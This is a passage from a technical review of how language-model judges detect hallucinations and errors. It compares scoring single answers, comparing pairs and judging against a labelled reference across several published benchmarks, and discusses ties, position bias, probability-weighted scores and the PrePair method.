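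Accuracy is close to balanced accuracy for the first two benchmarks because they had about as many right items as wrong ones. Luo and colleagues' altered replies outnumber the correct ones two to one, so a detector that always answered "Yes" would be right 67% of the time. Their table also gives the average recall over the two classes, which is balanced accuracy. For GPT-4-1106, it is 80.96%, while plain accuracy is 75.20%.

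The predictions below are calculated from the published single scores and do not appear in the papers.

| Benchmark and model | Balanced accuracy, single | Predicted on pairs | Observed on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HaluEval*, questions, ChatGPT | 62.6% | 67.5% | 49.2% |
| *HaluEval*, dialogue, ChatGPT | 72.4% | 80.0% | 68.7% |
| *HaluEval*, summaries, ChatGPT | 58.5% | 62.0% | 49.5% |
| *UHGEval*, GPT4-1106 | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
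| *UHGEval*, GPT4-0613 | 57.4% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| *UHGEval*, Xinyu2-70B | 55.0% | 57.1% | 57.9% |
| *UHGEval*, Qwen-14B | 50.6% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| *HalluDial*, GPT-4-1106 | 81.0% | 89.2% | 88.2% |
| *HalluDial*, GPT-3.5 | 73.9% | 81.8% | 71.9% |
| *HalluDial*, Vicuna 13B | 63.1% | 68.2% | 47.0% |

GPT-4-1106 scores within about a percentage point of the prediction on both benchmarks where researchers tested it. The match is just as close on the balanced subset of news articles, where the predicted score was 65.7% and the observed score was 65.3%. So the model that gained most clearly from pairs gained about as much as it would have by scoring each answer alone.

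The agreement on *HalluDial* depends on the assumption that each detector used the best threshold. A misplaced threshold makes a detector seem less sensitive than it is. GPT-4-1106's accuracy and balanced accuracy together imply that it caught about 64% of the wrong replies and passed about 98% of the right ones, so its threshold for flagging errors was far too high. Accounting for this raises the prediction to 96%, eight points above the observed 88%.

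That higher prediction, though, depends heavily on the assumption that both curves are normal and equally wide, because a pass rate of 98% lies in the tail of the curve. GPT-4-1106 also gave invalid replies in 3.26% of comparisons. If Luo and colleagues counted these as wrong, its valid choices were right about 91% of the time. The data are consistent with a small loss from comparison or no effect, and give little reason to suspect a gain.

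Qwen-14B is the best candidate for a real benefit from seeing both answers. It answered every item in both formats and scored four points higher than predicted, about three times the standard error. But its single score was barely above 50%, and a model that gives nearly every article the same verdict would also score about 50%, even if it had good evidence about which articles contained errors. Liang and colleagues don't report hits and false alarms separately, so a bad threshold remains a possible explanation. The same applies to Aquila-34B and the Baichuan models.

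The largest discrepancies are in the opposite direction. ChatGPT scored 11 to 18 points lower than predicted, GPT-3.5 scored 10 points lower on *HalluDial*, and Vicuna 13B scored 21 points lower. Unequal spreads of evidence could lower a prediction in this range by about three points, which is too little to close these gaps.

A simpler check needs no assumption about curves. A detector that ignored one answer in each pair could still match its balanced accuracy from judging single answers. ChatGPT fell short of this level on all three kinds of material, by 13, 4 and 9 points. GPT4-0613 and GPT-3.5 fell short by about two points, and Vicuna 13B by 16. For ChatGPT and Vicuna 13B, the second answer, or something else about the joint prompt, lowered accuracy.

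The scores in these comparisons may not be directly comparable. Luo and colleagues name the model in the joint test as GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 but give no version for the single judgments. They also don't say whether both tests covered the same replies. ChatGPT's score for judging single answers to questions also varies between studies. When Luo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo on Li and colleagues' questions, it scored 74.47%, compared with the original 62.59%. Luo and colleagues' standard prompt includes a passage of knowledge, which probably accounts for much of the rise.

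ChatGPT's threshold is uncertain too. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT missed the hallucination in 3,109 question items, 891 dialogue items and 3,868 summaries. If half of the 10,000 items of each kind were altered, it caught 38%, 82% and 23% of the errors. The predictions then rise to 72%, 81% and 72%, and the shortfalls grow. But the counts are inconsistent, since they include 3,106 missed summaries from a category that has only 2,614 members in the benchmark. The lower predictions in the table are therefore safer.

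### Why did some models do worse with two answers?

Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT became confused because the altered answers are so similar to the correct ones, and they explain its low scores on single judgments the same way. Similarity can make the task hard in both formats, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT did worse in one of them. If anything, two nearly identical answers should make the comparison easier, since the error must lie in the few words that differ.

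The way Li and colleagues built the benchmark may matter more. They showed ChatGPT two false answers together and used the one it chose as the altered answer. Whatever led ChatGPT to prefer that answer could have led it to do so again when the other option was correct. This selection would also lower scores when the model judges one answer alone, and no one has measured which format it affects more.

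Position bias is a likely cause of the open models' low accuracy in comparisons, because it lowers accuracy even after averaging over both orders. Vicuna 33B chose the second reply in about 95% of comparisons. Averaging its z-scores instead of its percentages raises its accuracy from 53% to about 62%, though this correction is approximate when the bias is so strong. Its balanced accuracy when judging single answers was only 51%, so seeing both answers may have made it somewhat more sensitive to hallucinations, but the bias hid the improvement.

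For other models, the order of the answers explains little. The same correction leaves Vicuna 13B at 46%. GPT-3.5 was only three points more accurate in one order than in the other, yet it fell ten points short. Unlike a single judgment, a joint comparison also requires the model to keep track of which label belongs to which text and to decide which of several differences is the error.

HalluciGen, a 2024 shared task in which several teams worked on the same data, shows both kinds of failure. The detector is given a source sentence and two paraphrases or translations, and must pick the one that the source does not support. If the source describes the weather as cold and wet, a paraphrase that says it is cold and windy is a hallucination, but one that says only that it is cold is not. The organizers made most of the errors by hand, for example by changing a date, a number or a gender.

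*The Two Sides of the Coin* (Bui, Brech and colleagues, 2024) describes three errors by a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For one German sentence, the model correctly explained that "Wirtschaftsprüferin" means a female auditor, but then swapped the two labels. It also rejected a translation for writing "kilometers" instead of "km", although the other translation used metres, and it treated "21. Januar" and "Jan. 21st" as different dates. A detector that answers "Yes" or "No" about one text has no labels to swap, but it can still misread a unit or a date.

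The question's wording can also change the result far more than the format did in any test above. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, ran HalluciGen with ten open models and six English prompts. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. F1 is close to accuracy for a model that uses both labels, and lower for one that keeps choosing the same side. On English paraphrases, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.35 when the prompt asked which text was a hallucination, and 0.87 when it asked which text the source supported.

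Both prompts ask for the same distinction, but the second asks for the right text instead of the wrong one, and the researchers reversed the answer afterwards. Not every model showed this effect, as Mixtral-8x7B stayed between 0.76 and 0.86 on all six prompts. GPT-4 was also sensitive to the prompt, and its accuracy on English paraphrases in Bui and colleagues' tests was 0.91 with one prompt and 0.73 with another. ChatGPT's 49% on Li and colleagues' questions may also reflect the wording of the prompt, which they did not publish.

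Mixtral-8x22B often replied that both texts were hallucinations, or that neither was, instead of choosing one. Gogoulou and colleagues counted such replies as invalid. It averaged 0.63 on English paraphrases, well below the 0.81 of the smaller Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-SW3-20B, a model for Scandinavian languages, named the first text as the hallucination in nearly every pair. Its instruction-tuned version sometimes replied that it could not tell without more context.

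HalluciGen has no judgments of single answers to compare with these results, but it includes a detector that scores each candidate separately. The organizers applied a small entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, to each candidate and labeled the one with weaker support as the hallucination. The table compares this detector's F1 scores with those of two language models that saw both candidates together.

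| Material | Entailment model, separate scores | GPT-4, best prompt | Llama 3 70B, mean of six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrases | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Swedish paraphrases | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| English to French | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| English to German | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The GPT-4 scores come from Bui and colleagues and the others from Gogoulou and colleagues. Each test set has only 100 to 119 pairs, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The entailment model never saw two candidates together, yet it did as well as GPT-4 on English paraphrases and clearly better on Swedish ones. The language models did better on translation from English, and Gogoulou and colleagues suspect that training on translations gave them an advantage there. The detectors differ as well as the formats, so the table cannot isolate the effect of comparison, but it does show that a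 detector can solve most of these pairs without comparing the candidates.

### Can a second answer replace knowledge?

Liang and colleagues argue that most models improved because the contrast between two texts reduced their need to recall facts. But the breakdown by type of news suggests that the models still had to recall a good deal. In joint comparison, GPT4-1106 chose correctly in 68.73% of cases about science, technology and health, but in only 54.77% of cases about general news, such as accidents, culture and the weather. Liang and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to what the training data cover.

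Seeing both answers gives the model little help. In the example from the prompt, one continuation quotes the coach of a basketball team from Berlin, and the other reports that the match took place a day earlier than usual. The second continuation contains no evidence about whether the coach exists. The model has to know his name or guess that the quotation sounds invented, as it would if it saw the first continuation alone.

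Telling the model where to look had a much larger effect than showing it a second continuation. Liang and colleagues also asked for verdicts on individual keywords, such as whether the coach's name in the continuation was realistic. GPT4-0613 judged 70.04% of these correctly, compared with 57.42% of whole continuations, and GPT4-1106 improved by a similar 12 points. The other nine models stayed at 50% to 54%. Judging a keyword is a different task from judging a text, so the gain doesn't measure only the effect of telling the model where to look. But it was four times as large as GPT4-1106's gain from a second continuation, and only models that were already ahead improved.

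Supplying facts helped weaker models too. When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT relevant passages from Wikipedia, its accuracy in judging single answers to questions rose from 62.59% to 76.83%, but its accuracy on dialogue rose by less than two points. Asking ChatGPT to reason step by step before a single judgment lowered its accuracy on questions and dialogue and raised it on summaries, by three points at most. Of the three changes they tried, only adding the correct answer reduced its accuracy by more than three points.

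Access to a passage may also explain why GPT-4-1106 found the wrong reply in 88% of Luo and colleagues' pairs but in only 60% of the news pairs. The two benchmarks also differ in language and in the origin of their errors, and models usually catch deliberately written errors more easily. The gap was almost as large when the model judged single answers, with balanced accuracy of 81% on Luo and colleagues' benchmark and 57% on the news benchmark. The material therefore mattered far more than whether the model saw one answer or two.

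### Tests of newer models

All of these figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, including the open models in Gogoulou and colleagues' 2025 study. Current models are better at judging single answers. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached a balanced accuracy of 81.61% in single judgments on one type of hallucination, with 1,621 test items. If its threshold was optimal, it should find the wrong answer in about 90% of matched pairs even if comparing the answers gave it no advantage. A joint score of 88%, which looked impressive for GPT-4-1106, would then be slightly below what gpt-6-sol's single judgments predict.

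Some newer tests combine judging with choosing, but they don't isolate the effect of comparison. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) describes a shared task with 600 questions. A system first decides whether a model's answer is a hallucination, then picks the correct answer from six options. Guessing gives about 17% on the second step, and the options are not simply the judged answer and its correction. The official score weights the two steps equally, so a system that judges well and chooses badly can get the same score as one that does the reverse.

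## Does comparison catch small edits that separate scores miss?

Comparison catches some small factual errors that separate scores miss, partly because a judge scoring one answer at a time often gives the original and the altered answer the same score. The most detailed evidence comes from *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, FBI, includes separate scores for both answers in each pair, which the older hallucination tests lacked.

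GPT-4-Turbo wrote long answers to questions from public test sets, then made altered copies in 22 categories of error, covering facts, reasoning, instruction following and long-form writing. A factual alteration might replace Poland with London, change 1987 to 1887, reverse a statement or delete an important fact. Seventeen graduate students checked the altered answers against the originals and counted an alteration as an error only if it deserved a lower score. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain errors and 516 contain only harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

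GPT-4-Turbo then judged the answers with five prompts for separate scoring, five for joint comparison and one that supplied the original as a labelled reference. The table gives the share of errors it missed with the best prompt of each type.

| Kind of error | Separate scoring | Joint comparison | With a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Reasoning | 22% | 27% | 4% |
| Long-form writing | 57% | 64% | 26% |
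| Following instructions | 57% | 59% | 49% |

Comparison reduced the miss rate for factual errors by 12 points and slightly increased it for every other type of error. Of all 1,884 errors, the best single prompt for separate scoring caught 966 and the best for joint comparison caught 979, so the two formats performed almost equally well overall.

Other judges also caught more factual errors when they compared answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of factual errors when it scored answers separately and 58% when it compared two, and Llama 3 70B's miss rate fell from 95% to 69%. Both also did better on reasoning when they compared, so the reversal on reasoning is specific to GPT-4-Turbo.

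Counting deleted facts as errors reduces the measured benefit of comparison. GPT-4-Turbo missed 64% of deletions when it scored answers separately and 87% when it compared them. An answer can still be entirely true after a fact is deleted, and then a judge looking for false statements has no reason to prefer the original. Deletions are not hallucinations in the sense used here. Without them, GPT-4-Turbo missed 53% of factual errors when it scored answers separately, 34% when it compared them and 4% when it had a reference.

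The instructions mattered as much as the format. Each row of the next table compares prompts with similar instructions. "Naming the quality" means telling the judge what to look for, such as hallucination in answers to factual questions.

| Instructions | Facts missed, separate | Facts missed, joint | Reasoning missed, separate | Reasoning missed, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 67% | 52% | 22% | 36% |
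| Verdict and explanation | 54% | 46% | 25% | 35% |
| Rubric or rules | 73% | 63% | 33% | 41% |
| Naming the quality | 74% | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| Naming the quality, with rubric or rules | 76% | 42% | 37% | 32% |

The 38% comes from the published counts, although the paper's summary gives 43%. Comparison improved detection of factual errors in every row, by 8 to 34 points. It improved detection of reasoning errors only when the prompt named the quality being judged. A study that tried only one prompt per format could therefore have reported almost any gain in this range, or a loss.

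### Three definitions of a miss

These percentages measure different kinds of failure. In separate scoring, Doddapaneni and colleagues count a miss when the altered answer scores at least as high as the original. In joint comparison, they count a miss unless the judge chooses the original in both orders. With a reference, they count a miss when the altered answer receives a perfect 10.

The rule for joint comparison is the strictest, because the judge has to choose the original answer in both orders. With the prompt that worked best on factual errors, GPT-4-Turbo gave usable verdicts on 476 pairs. In both orders, it chose the original for 278 pairs and the altered answer for 2. It called 68 pairs ties, and its verdict on the other 128 changed with the order. So nearly all of its misses were ties or inconsistent verdicts, rather than consistent preferences for the false answer.

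If ties and verdicts that change with the order of the answers each earn half a point, joint comparison scores 79% on facts and separate scoring scores at most 73%. The second figure is an upper limit because the published counts combine ties with cases in which the altered answer scored higher. Counting this way shrinks the gap from 12 points to about 6. Separate scoring reaches at most 89% on reasoning and 71% on long-form writing, while joint comparison reaches 86% and 68%. These differences are too small to show that comparison harmed the judge. Half a point may also be too little for some changed verdicts, since a judge that chose the original in one order and a tie in the other deserves three quarters of a point.

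Allowing ties also changes the task, because the judge must then decide how serious a flaw has to be before it prefers the other answer. GPT-4-Turbo called a tie on 58 of 100 pairs in which one answer contained added spelling mistakes, and on 57 of 71 in which one answer had events or steps in the wrong order. It may have missed these flaws, or detected them but judged them too minor to matter.

The rule for scoring with a reference is more lenient, since only a 10 counts as a miss. GPT-4-Turbo gave 53 of the 483 factually altered answers a 10 and another 108 a 9. If a 9 also counted as a miss, the share missed would rise from 11% to 33%. Counting a 9 as a catch is reasonable because the original should score 10 when the judge compares it with itself. But a judge that deducts a point for any change in wording would then appear to catch every altered answer.

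### Harmless edits as a check

The 516 harmless edits show which judges mark down answers just for differing from the reference. Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of factual errors when given a reference, the best result, but it also gave a perfect score to only 13% of the harmless edits.

The next table combines both measures. An edit counts as "left alone" if the score stayed the same, the judge showed no preference, or, with a reference, the answer received a 10. The last column is the mean of the other two, which is balanced accuracy with harmless edits counted as right answers.

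| Judge and format | Factual errors caught | Harmless edits left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, separate, explanation | 46% | 71% | 58% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, separate, rubric | 27% | 96% | 62% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, joint, verdict only | 48% | 93% | 71% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, joint, quality and rules | 58% | 72% | 65% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reference | 89% | 63% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reference | 93% | 33% | 63% |
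| Llama 3 70B, reference | 99% | 13% | 56% |

The separate-scoring prompt that missed the fewest factual errors also reacted to 29% of the harmless edits. The plainest joint-comparison prompt was better, because it caught about as many factual errors and reacted to only 7% of the harmless edits. This result is stronger evidence for comparison than the difference between 54% and 42%, since a lower threshold for reacting to edits could not produce it alone.

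The figures are still approximate. The harmless edits come from all four kinds of material, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote some of them as paraphrases, which can change far more words than swapping a date does. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the originals and made the alterations it was judging.

### How a coarse scale hides an error

If a judge would rate a long answer 8.3 and the same answer with one false date 7.9, rounding to whole numbers gives both an 8. If unrounded ratings are spread evenly between whole numbers, an error that lowers the rating by 0.4 changes the rounded score 40% of the time and leaves a tie the other 60%. With ties counted as half correct, the judge's accuracy on such pairs is 70%, even though its unrounded ratings would put every pair in the right order.

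Separate scoring works worst for small edits to long answers, since a single false date hardly affects the overall quality that many scoring prompts ask about. The judge may notice the error and still not lower the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo check whether GPT-4-Turbo's explanations for its scores reported mistakes. When the prompt named hallucination as the quality to judge, 356 factual errors did not lower the score, and the explanations reported a mistake in 111 of these cases. With the plain explanation prompt, they did so in only 21 of 260 cases. Errors that the judge noticed but did not penalize therefore account for some of the misses, but not most.

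Ties are also the main reason for the large gain in *PersEvalBench*, the benchmark on the use of personal information. In one of its 403 conversations, a user insists on an online degree and later says that a partly in-person programme is fine. The right reply reflects this change, while the altered one still filters for online programmes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both replies and was told to keep them similar in correctness, detail and style. Five judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, rated how appropriately each reply used the conversation.

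If each tie counts as half a success, joint comparison's gain falls from 26 points to 8. Ties were most common, at 50.5%, when a reply relied on outdated information or gave a preference the wrong weight. Such replies use the conversation, which may be why a middling score seemed right for both versions.

When the same judges assessed single replies from a sample of 50 conversations, they recognized 64.4% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the correct replies, for a balanced accuracy (S) of about 76%. P is about 81% and J is 89%. Of the 13 points between single judgment and joint comparison, about 5 come from measurement and 8 from seeing both replies. This split is rough because the sample is small and most of the errors counted as recognized only if the judge also named the right type.

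The 8-point advantage helps only when both replies are available. *PersEvalBench* warns that high pairwise accuracy does not mean a judge can assess one reply reliably, because in normal use there is no second reply to compare it with.

### Finer scales and probability-weighted scores

Doddapaneni and colleagues tried a scale with more steps, 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 3, and GPT-4-Turbo caught only slightly more errors. In the rounding example, halving the size of each step would double the share of errors that change the score. Either GPT-4-Turbo did not use the extra steps, or the size of the steps was not its main limitation.

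In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 gave many pairs of replies tied scores even on a scale from 0 to 100, but it could often tell the tied replies apart when it compared them directly. On 3,662 tied pairs where the reference labels favoured one reply, GPT-5 almost always chose one when it saw both, and 78.5% of its choices matched the labels. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the labels differed least to 94.1% where they differed most. These figures do not show whether GPT-5 could have told the replies apart without seeing them together.

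A model's output probabilities can reveal a difference between two answers that receive the same score. Before the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible number, and normally only the most likely one appears. Suppose it gives the original answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and the altered answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. Both receive an 8, but their averages weighted by probability are 8.4 and 7.6. This difference appears even though the model never compared the answers.

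Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared using a judge's most likely score with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. They tested both methods on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of better and worse replies, and counted a tie as half correct. When the judges scored replies separately from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, the weighted average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 72.2% to 79.3%. On pairs where GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied, the weighted average picked the better reply 72% of the time. So some information about which reply was better was missing from the most likely scores but could be recovered without showing the judge a second reply.

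Extending the scale from 9 to 99 points cut GPT-4o's tie rate from 16% to 3% when the tester calculated the weighted average and then rounded it. When the tester used the most likely number instead, the tie rate rose from 17% to 20%.

The weighted average also lowers the estimated benefit of comparison. When the testers counted only the most likely output, GPT-4o scored 84.0% judging answers separately and 89.7% judging them together, a gain of 5.7 points. With weighted probabilities in both formats, the scores were 88.0% and 90.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. More than half of the 5.7-point gain therefore came from how the testers read the judge's output. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, so the proportion could differ for small factual edits.

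This remedy works less well when the model is asked to explain its judgment before giving a score. After GPT-4o had written an explanation, its score probabilities were spread over less than half as wide a range, because the explanation had already committed it to one view. The weighted average then improved on the most likely score by only 2.3 points. For models that always reason before they answer, a tester could instead collect several scores and average them, though this takes several times as much computation.

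Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, combined a 100-point scale with weighted averages. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts between separate scores and joint verdicts fell from 23.32% to 14.89% of pairs. They also count a pair as a conflict if its two answers get equal scores but the joint verdict favors one, so reducing ties almost automatically reduces conflicts. Both formats can also agree on the wrong answer, so a drop in conflicts is weaker evidence than a gain in accuracy.

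Probabilities can also help settle comparisons in which the verdict changes with the order of the answers. The judge may have been confident in one order and nearly undecided in the other, and adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner takes that difference into account. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, this raised the small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% in comparisons that allowed ties. GPT-4-Turbo's 128 changed verdicts on factual pairs may have contained similar information, but counting them all as misses discards it.

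### Why a labelled reference helps more than an unlabelled pair

A judge comparing two unlabelled answers can see where they differ, but it still has to know or work out which version is true. If one answer is labelled as correct, the judge only has to notice the difference and recognize that it changes the meaning.

Suppose a judge detects every difference between two answers but can identify the true version of only 60% of the altered facts. If it picks at random on the rest, it will choose correctly in 80% of unlabelled pairs. With a correct reference, it could reach 100%. A reference should therefore help most when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge, and least when it can find the error by reasoning or when the error does not contradict the reference.

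GPT-4-Turbo's results on FBI mostly fit this account. It missed 27% of reversed statements when comparing unlabelled pairs, but none of the 91 when it had a reference. For deleted facts, the share missed fell only from 87% to 52%, because a shorter answer may not contradict the reference. A reference also helped little when the altered answer ignored a requested sequence, and GPT-4-Turbo gave 39 of 49 such answers a 10. The results for reasoning errors fit less clearly. Misses fell from 27% to 4% with a reference, although a judge could in principle check the calculation without one. A worked solution evidently helps the judge avoid its own mistakes.

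A judge's own knowledge can still affect its verdict when an answer is labelled as the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones and told thirteen judges to mark answers by the reference they were given, so an answer that repeated a false reference should have counted as correct. With true references, most judges were right more than 90% of the time. With random false references for science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing.

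The judges mainly failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. When the false reference matched a judge's own answer, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that judges combine the reference with their own knowledge, and that a true reference works so well partly because the two usually agree. Newer models can follow the reference more strictly. GPT-5's accuracy on the same science questions fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The accuracy of a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters fell to 49.3% in its ordinary version but only to 85.2% in its reasoning version.

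It may help if a judge sometimes ignores a reference that is out of date, because the judge's own knowledge may be correct. Ignoring the reference is harmful when it contains news the judge has not learned, or when the task is to check an answer against a fictional passage. Testers can measure how often a judge ignores references by including some false ones, just as they can include harmless edits to check whether a judge marks down every difference.

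## When does comparison make a judge worse?

Comparison makes a judge worse when the wrong answer looks better than the right one, for instance because it is longer, more fluent or more confident in tone. These surface cues have no bearing on whether an answer is correct. A second answer gives the judge something to compare length and tone against, so differences in style become easier to notice and can outweigh the criterion the judge was told to apply.

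*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a job interview. An employer choosing between two engineers may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. The paper also cites experiments from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by attending to only part of the information. Nobody has shown that language models fail for the same reason, but experiments can test the idea.

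Suppose that, in the signal detection model, a judge has d' = 1 and the wrong answer is the more polished one. If polish adds 0.2 units of evidence for that answer, accuracy on pairs is Φ((1 − 0.2)/√2), or 71%. If seeing the answers side by side raises this to 1.5 units, accuracy falls to Φ((1 − 1.5)/√2), or 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

The same preference for polished answers does less harm when polish is unrelated to correctness. The judge is then right 96% of the time when the right answer is the polished one and 36% when it isn't, which averages to 66%, compared with 76% for a judge that ignores style. If the better answers are usually the polished ones, the preference raises the score. Comparison can therefore raise a judge's score on one test and lower it on another.

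### Answers built to mislead

Jeong and colleagues ran both kinds of test. One, LLMBar-Adversarial, contains 319 pairs in which one output follows an instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the instruction is to argue for new animal welfare laws, and the misleading output is a long, well-organized argument for environmental laws. The other test, MT-Bench, has 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot replies.

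For separate scoring, the judge rated each output from 1 to 5. On the misleading pairs, the prompts for both formats told the judge to prioritise following the instruction. Both formats produce a choice between the same two outputs, so the arithmetic advantage of pairs over single judgments does not apply.

| Judge | Misleading, separate | Misleading, joint | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, joint |
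|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 51.55% | 60.65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.44% | 48.59% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 61.72% | 67.20% |
| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 54.64% | 67.90% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 52.29% | 69.41% |

When judges saw both outputs, all of them did worse on the misleading pairs, and all those tested on MT-Bench did better there. GPT-4o judged only 6 fewer of the 319 misleading pairs correctly, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

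GPT-3.5 chose the misleading output in almost two-thirds of joint comparisons. Scoring the outputs separately removed this bias, but the scores identified the right output barely more often than chance.

LLMBar also includes 100 ordinary pairs, on which the format made little difference. GPT-3.5 scored 81% with separate scoring and 82% with joint comparison, GPT-4 93% and 95%, GPT-4o-mini 91% and 87%, and GPT-4o 96% and 97%. The sample is small, but these results suggest that the large losses came from the misleading outputs, not the prompts. A benchmark whose surface cues nearly always favour the wrong output also cannot be used to estimate how often comparison makes a judge worse in everyday use.

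### How much of the MT-Bench gain comes from ties?

On the misleading pairs, Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability, so ties were rare. On MT-Bench they used whole numbers from 1 to 5, because the human labels there include ties. Tied scores then counted as correct only if people had also called the pair a tie.

When the models scored replies separately, GPT-4o agreed with people nine percentage points less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o was the better judge on the misleading pairs, so the most likely explanation for its lower agreement is that it gave more replies the same rating.

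A third test, RewardBench-Chat, has 358 pairs, none labeled a tie, and Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores on it. GPT-4o reached 90.22% with separate scoring and 93.85% with joint comparison, so its gap shrank from 17 points to under 4. GPT-4's gap shrank from 13 points to 7. GPT-3.5's grew from 9 points to 12, so ties don't seem to explain its gain from joint comparison at all.

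These pairs are also easier, so there is less room for a gap between the two formats. Joint comparison removed about 36% of GPT-4o's errors on MT-Bench and about 37% on RewardBench-Chat. Ties probably inflate the MT-Bench figures for the two strongest judges. The data don't show by how much, but some benefit remains when ties are excluded.

Landesberg's study of GPT-5 allows a closer estimate of how much ties contribute to the gap between formats. Joint comparison led by 20 points when ties received half credit. When each format was scored only on the pairs it did not tie, joint comparison agreed with the labels on 81.1% and separate scoring on 75.2%. This six-point gap is probably too small, since pairs that receive different scores tend to be easier. Ties therefore account for at most about 14 of the 20 points.

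### PrePair: separate reviews before a joint choice

Jeong and colleagues also examined why judges chose misleading outputs. They had GPT-3.5 list the strengths and weaknesses of both outputs before choosing, and then they read 100 of its wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the output it went on to choose.

In the animal welfare example, GPT-3.5 listed as a weakness that the longer text was not about animal welfare, then chose it anyway. It also faulted the correct output for having fewer details and examples than the other. It could not have made that complaint if it had read the correct output alone.

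The prompt demanded weaknesses for every output, so the judge may have listed equally serious ones against the right outputs. The count still suggests that GPT-3.5 often noticed the flaw and gave it too little weight. Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PrePair, therefore separates the search for flaws from the choice:

1. The judge sees the instruction and the first output alone and writes a short review of its critical faults, without a score.
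2. In a separate prompt, the judge reviews the second output in the same way.
3. A final prompt shows the instruction, both outputs and both reviews, and the judge chooses.

One instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. The correct output described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the misleading one listed many uses of AI. GPT-3.5 preferred the list for its breadth when it explained its reasoning after seeing both outputs, but when it reviewed the list alone, it identified that the instruction had asked for a single example.

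PrePair takes three calls per pair instead of one, although the tester can reuse an output's review in other pairs. The next table shows accuracy on the misleading pairs. The "joint reviews" column is a control in which the judge saw both outputs while writing both reviews.

| Judge | Joint comparison | Joint reviews | PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.05% | 37.62% | 54.23% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75% | 43.26% | 53.60% |
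| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.59% | 61.44% | 70.84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.03% | 68.65% | 78.06% |
| GPT-4 | 77.74% | 78.37% | 80.88% |
| GPT-4o | 85.89% | 86.21% | 86.21% |

PrePair improved joint comparison by 11 points on average. Jeong and colleagues report a 24.48% improvement because they average the relative gains. For most judges, reviewing the outputs in isolation helped much more than reviewing them together, as the proposed mechanism predicts. GPT-4o scored the same either way.

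On these pairs, PrePair clearly beat separate scoring only with Llama 3.1, which gained nine points. PrePair's advantage over separate scoring was on MT-Bench, where it kept most of the benefit of comparison, scoring between three points below and one point above plain joint comparison.

*Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (Li, Peng and Xu, 2026) later tested PrePair with two 8-billion-parameter judges on four sets of pairs. PrePair scored below plain joint comparison in seven of the eight combinations of judge and set, by 3 to 20 points. Llama 3.1 8B had gained 22 points from PrePair on the misleading pairs, but on RewardBench PrePair lowered its score from 75.2% to 62.2%. Unreadable replies counted as errors, which may explain part of the loss. PrePair is therefore worth using mainly where testers expect answers that look better than they are.

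### Choosing a method for each task

No single method was best in all of the tests by Li, Peng and Xu. Their system uses labelled development pairs to choose how each judge should gather evidence on each benchmark. It can combine the verdicts of several judging methods, pick one method for each pair, or have the judge write its own reference answer.

Qwen 3 8B judged most accurately on JudgeBench, which contains hard questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, when it first solved the problem without seeing either answer, then checked each answer separately against its solution. Its accuracy was 70.7%, against 58.5% for direct joint comparison and 66.7% for joint comparison with reasoning. With only 246 test pairs, its lead over joint comparison with reasoning could be due to chance. But the judge did well without seeing the two answers together, even though more than half of its solutions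 on the development pairs reached the length limit.

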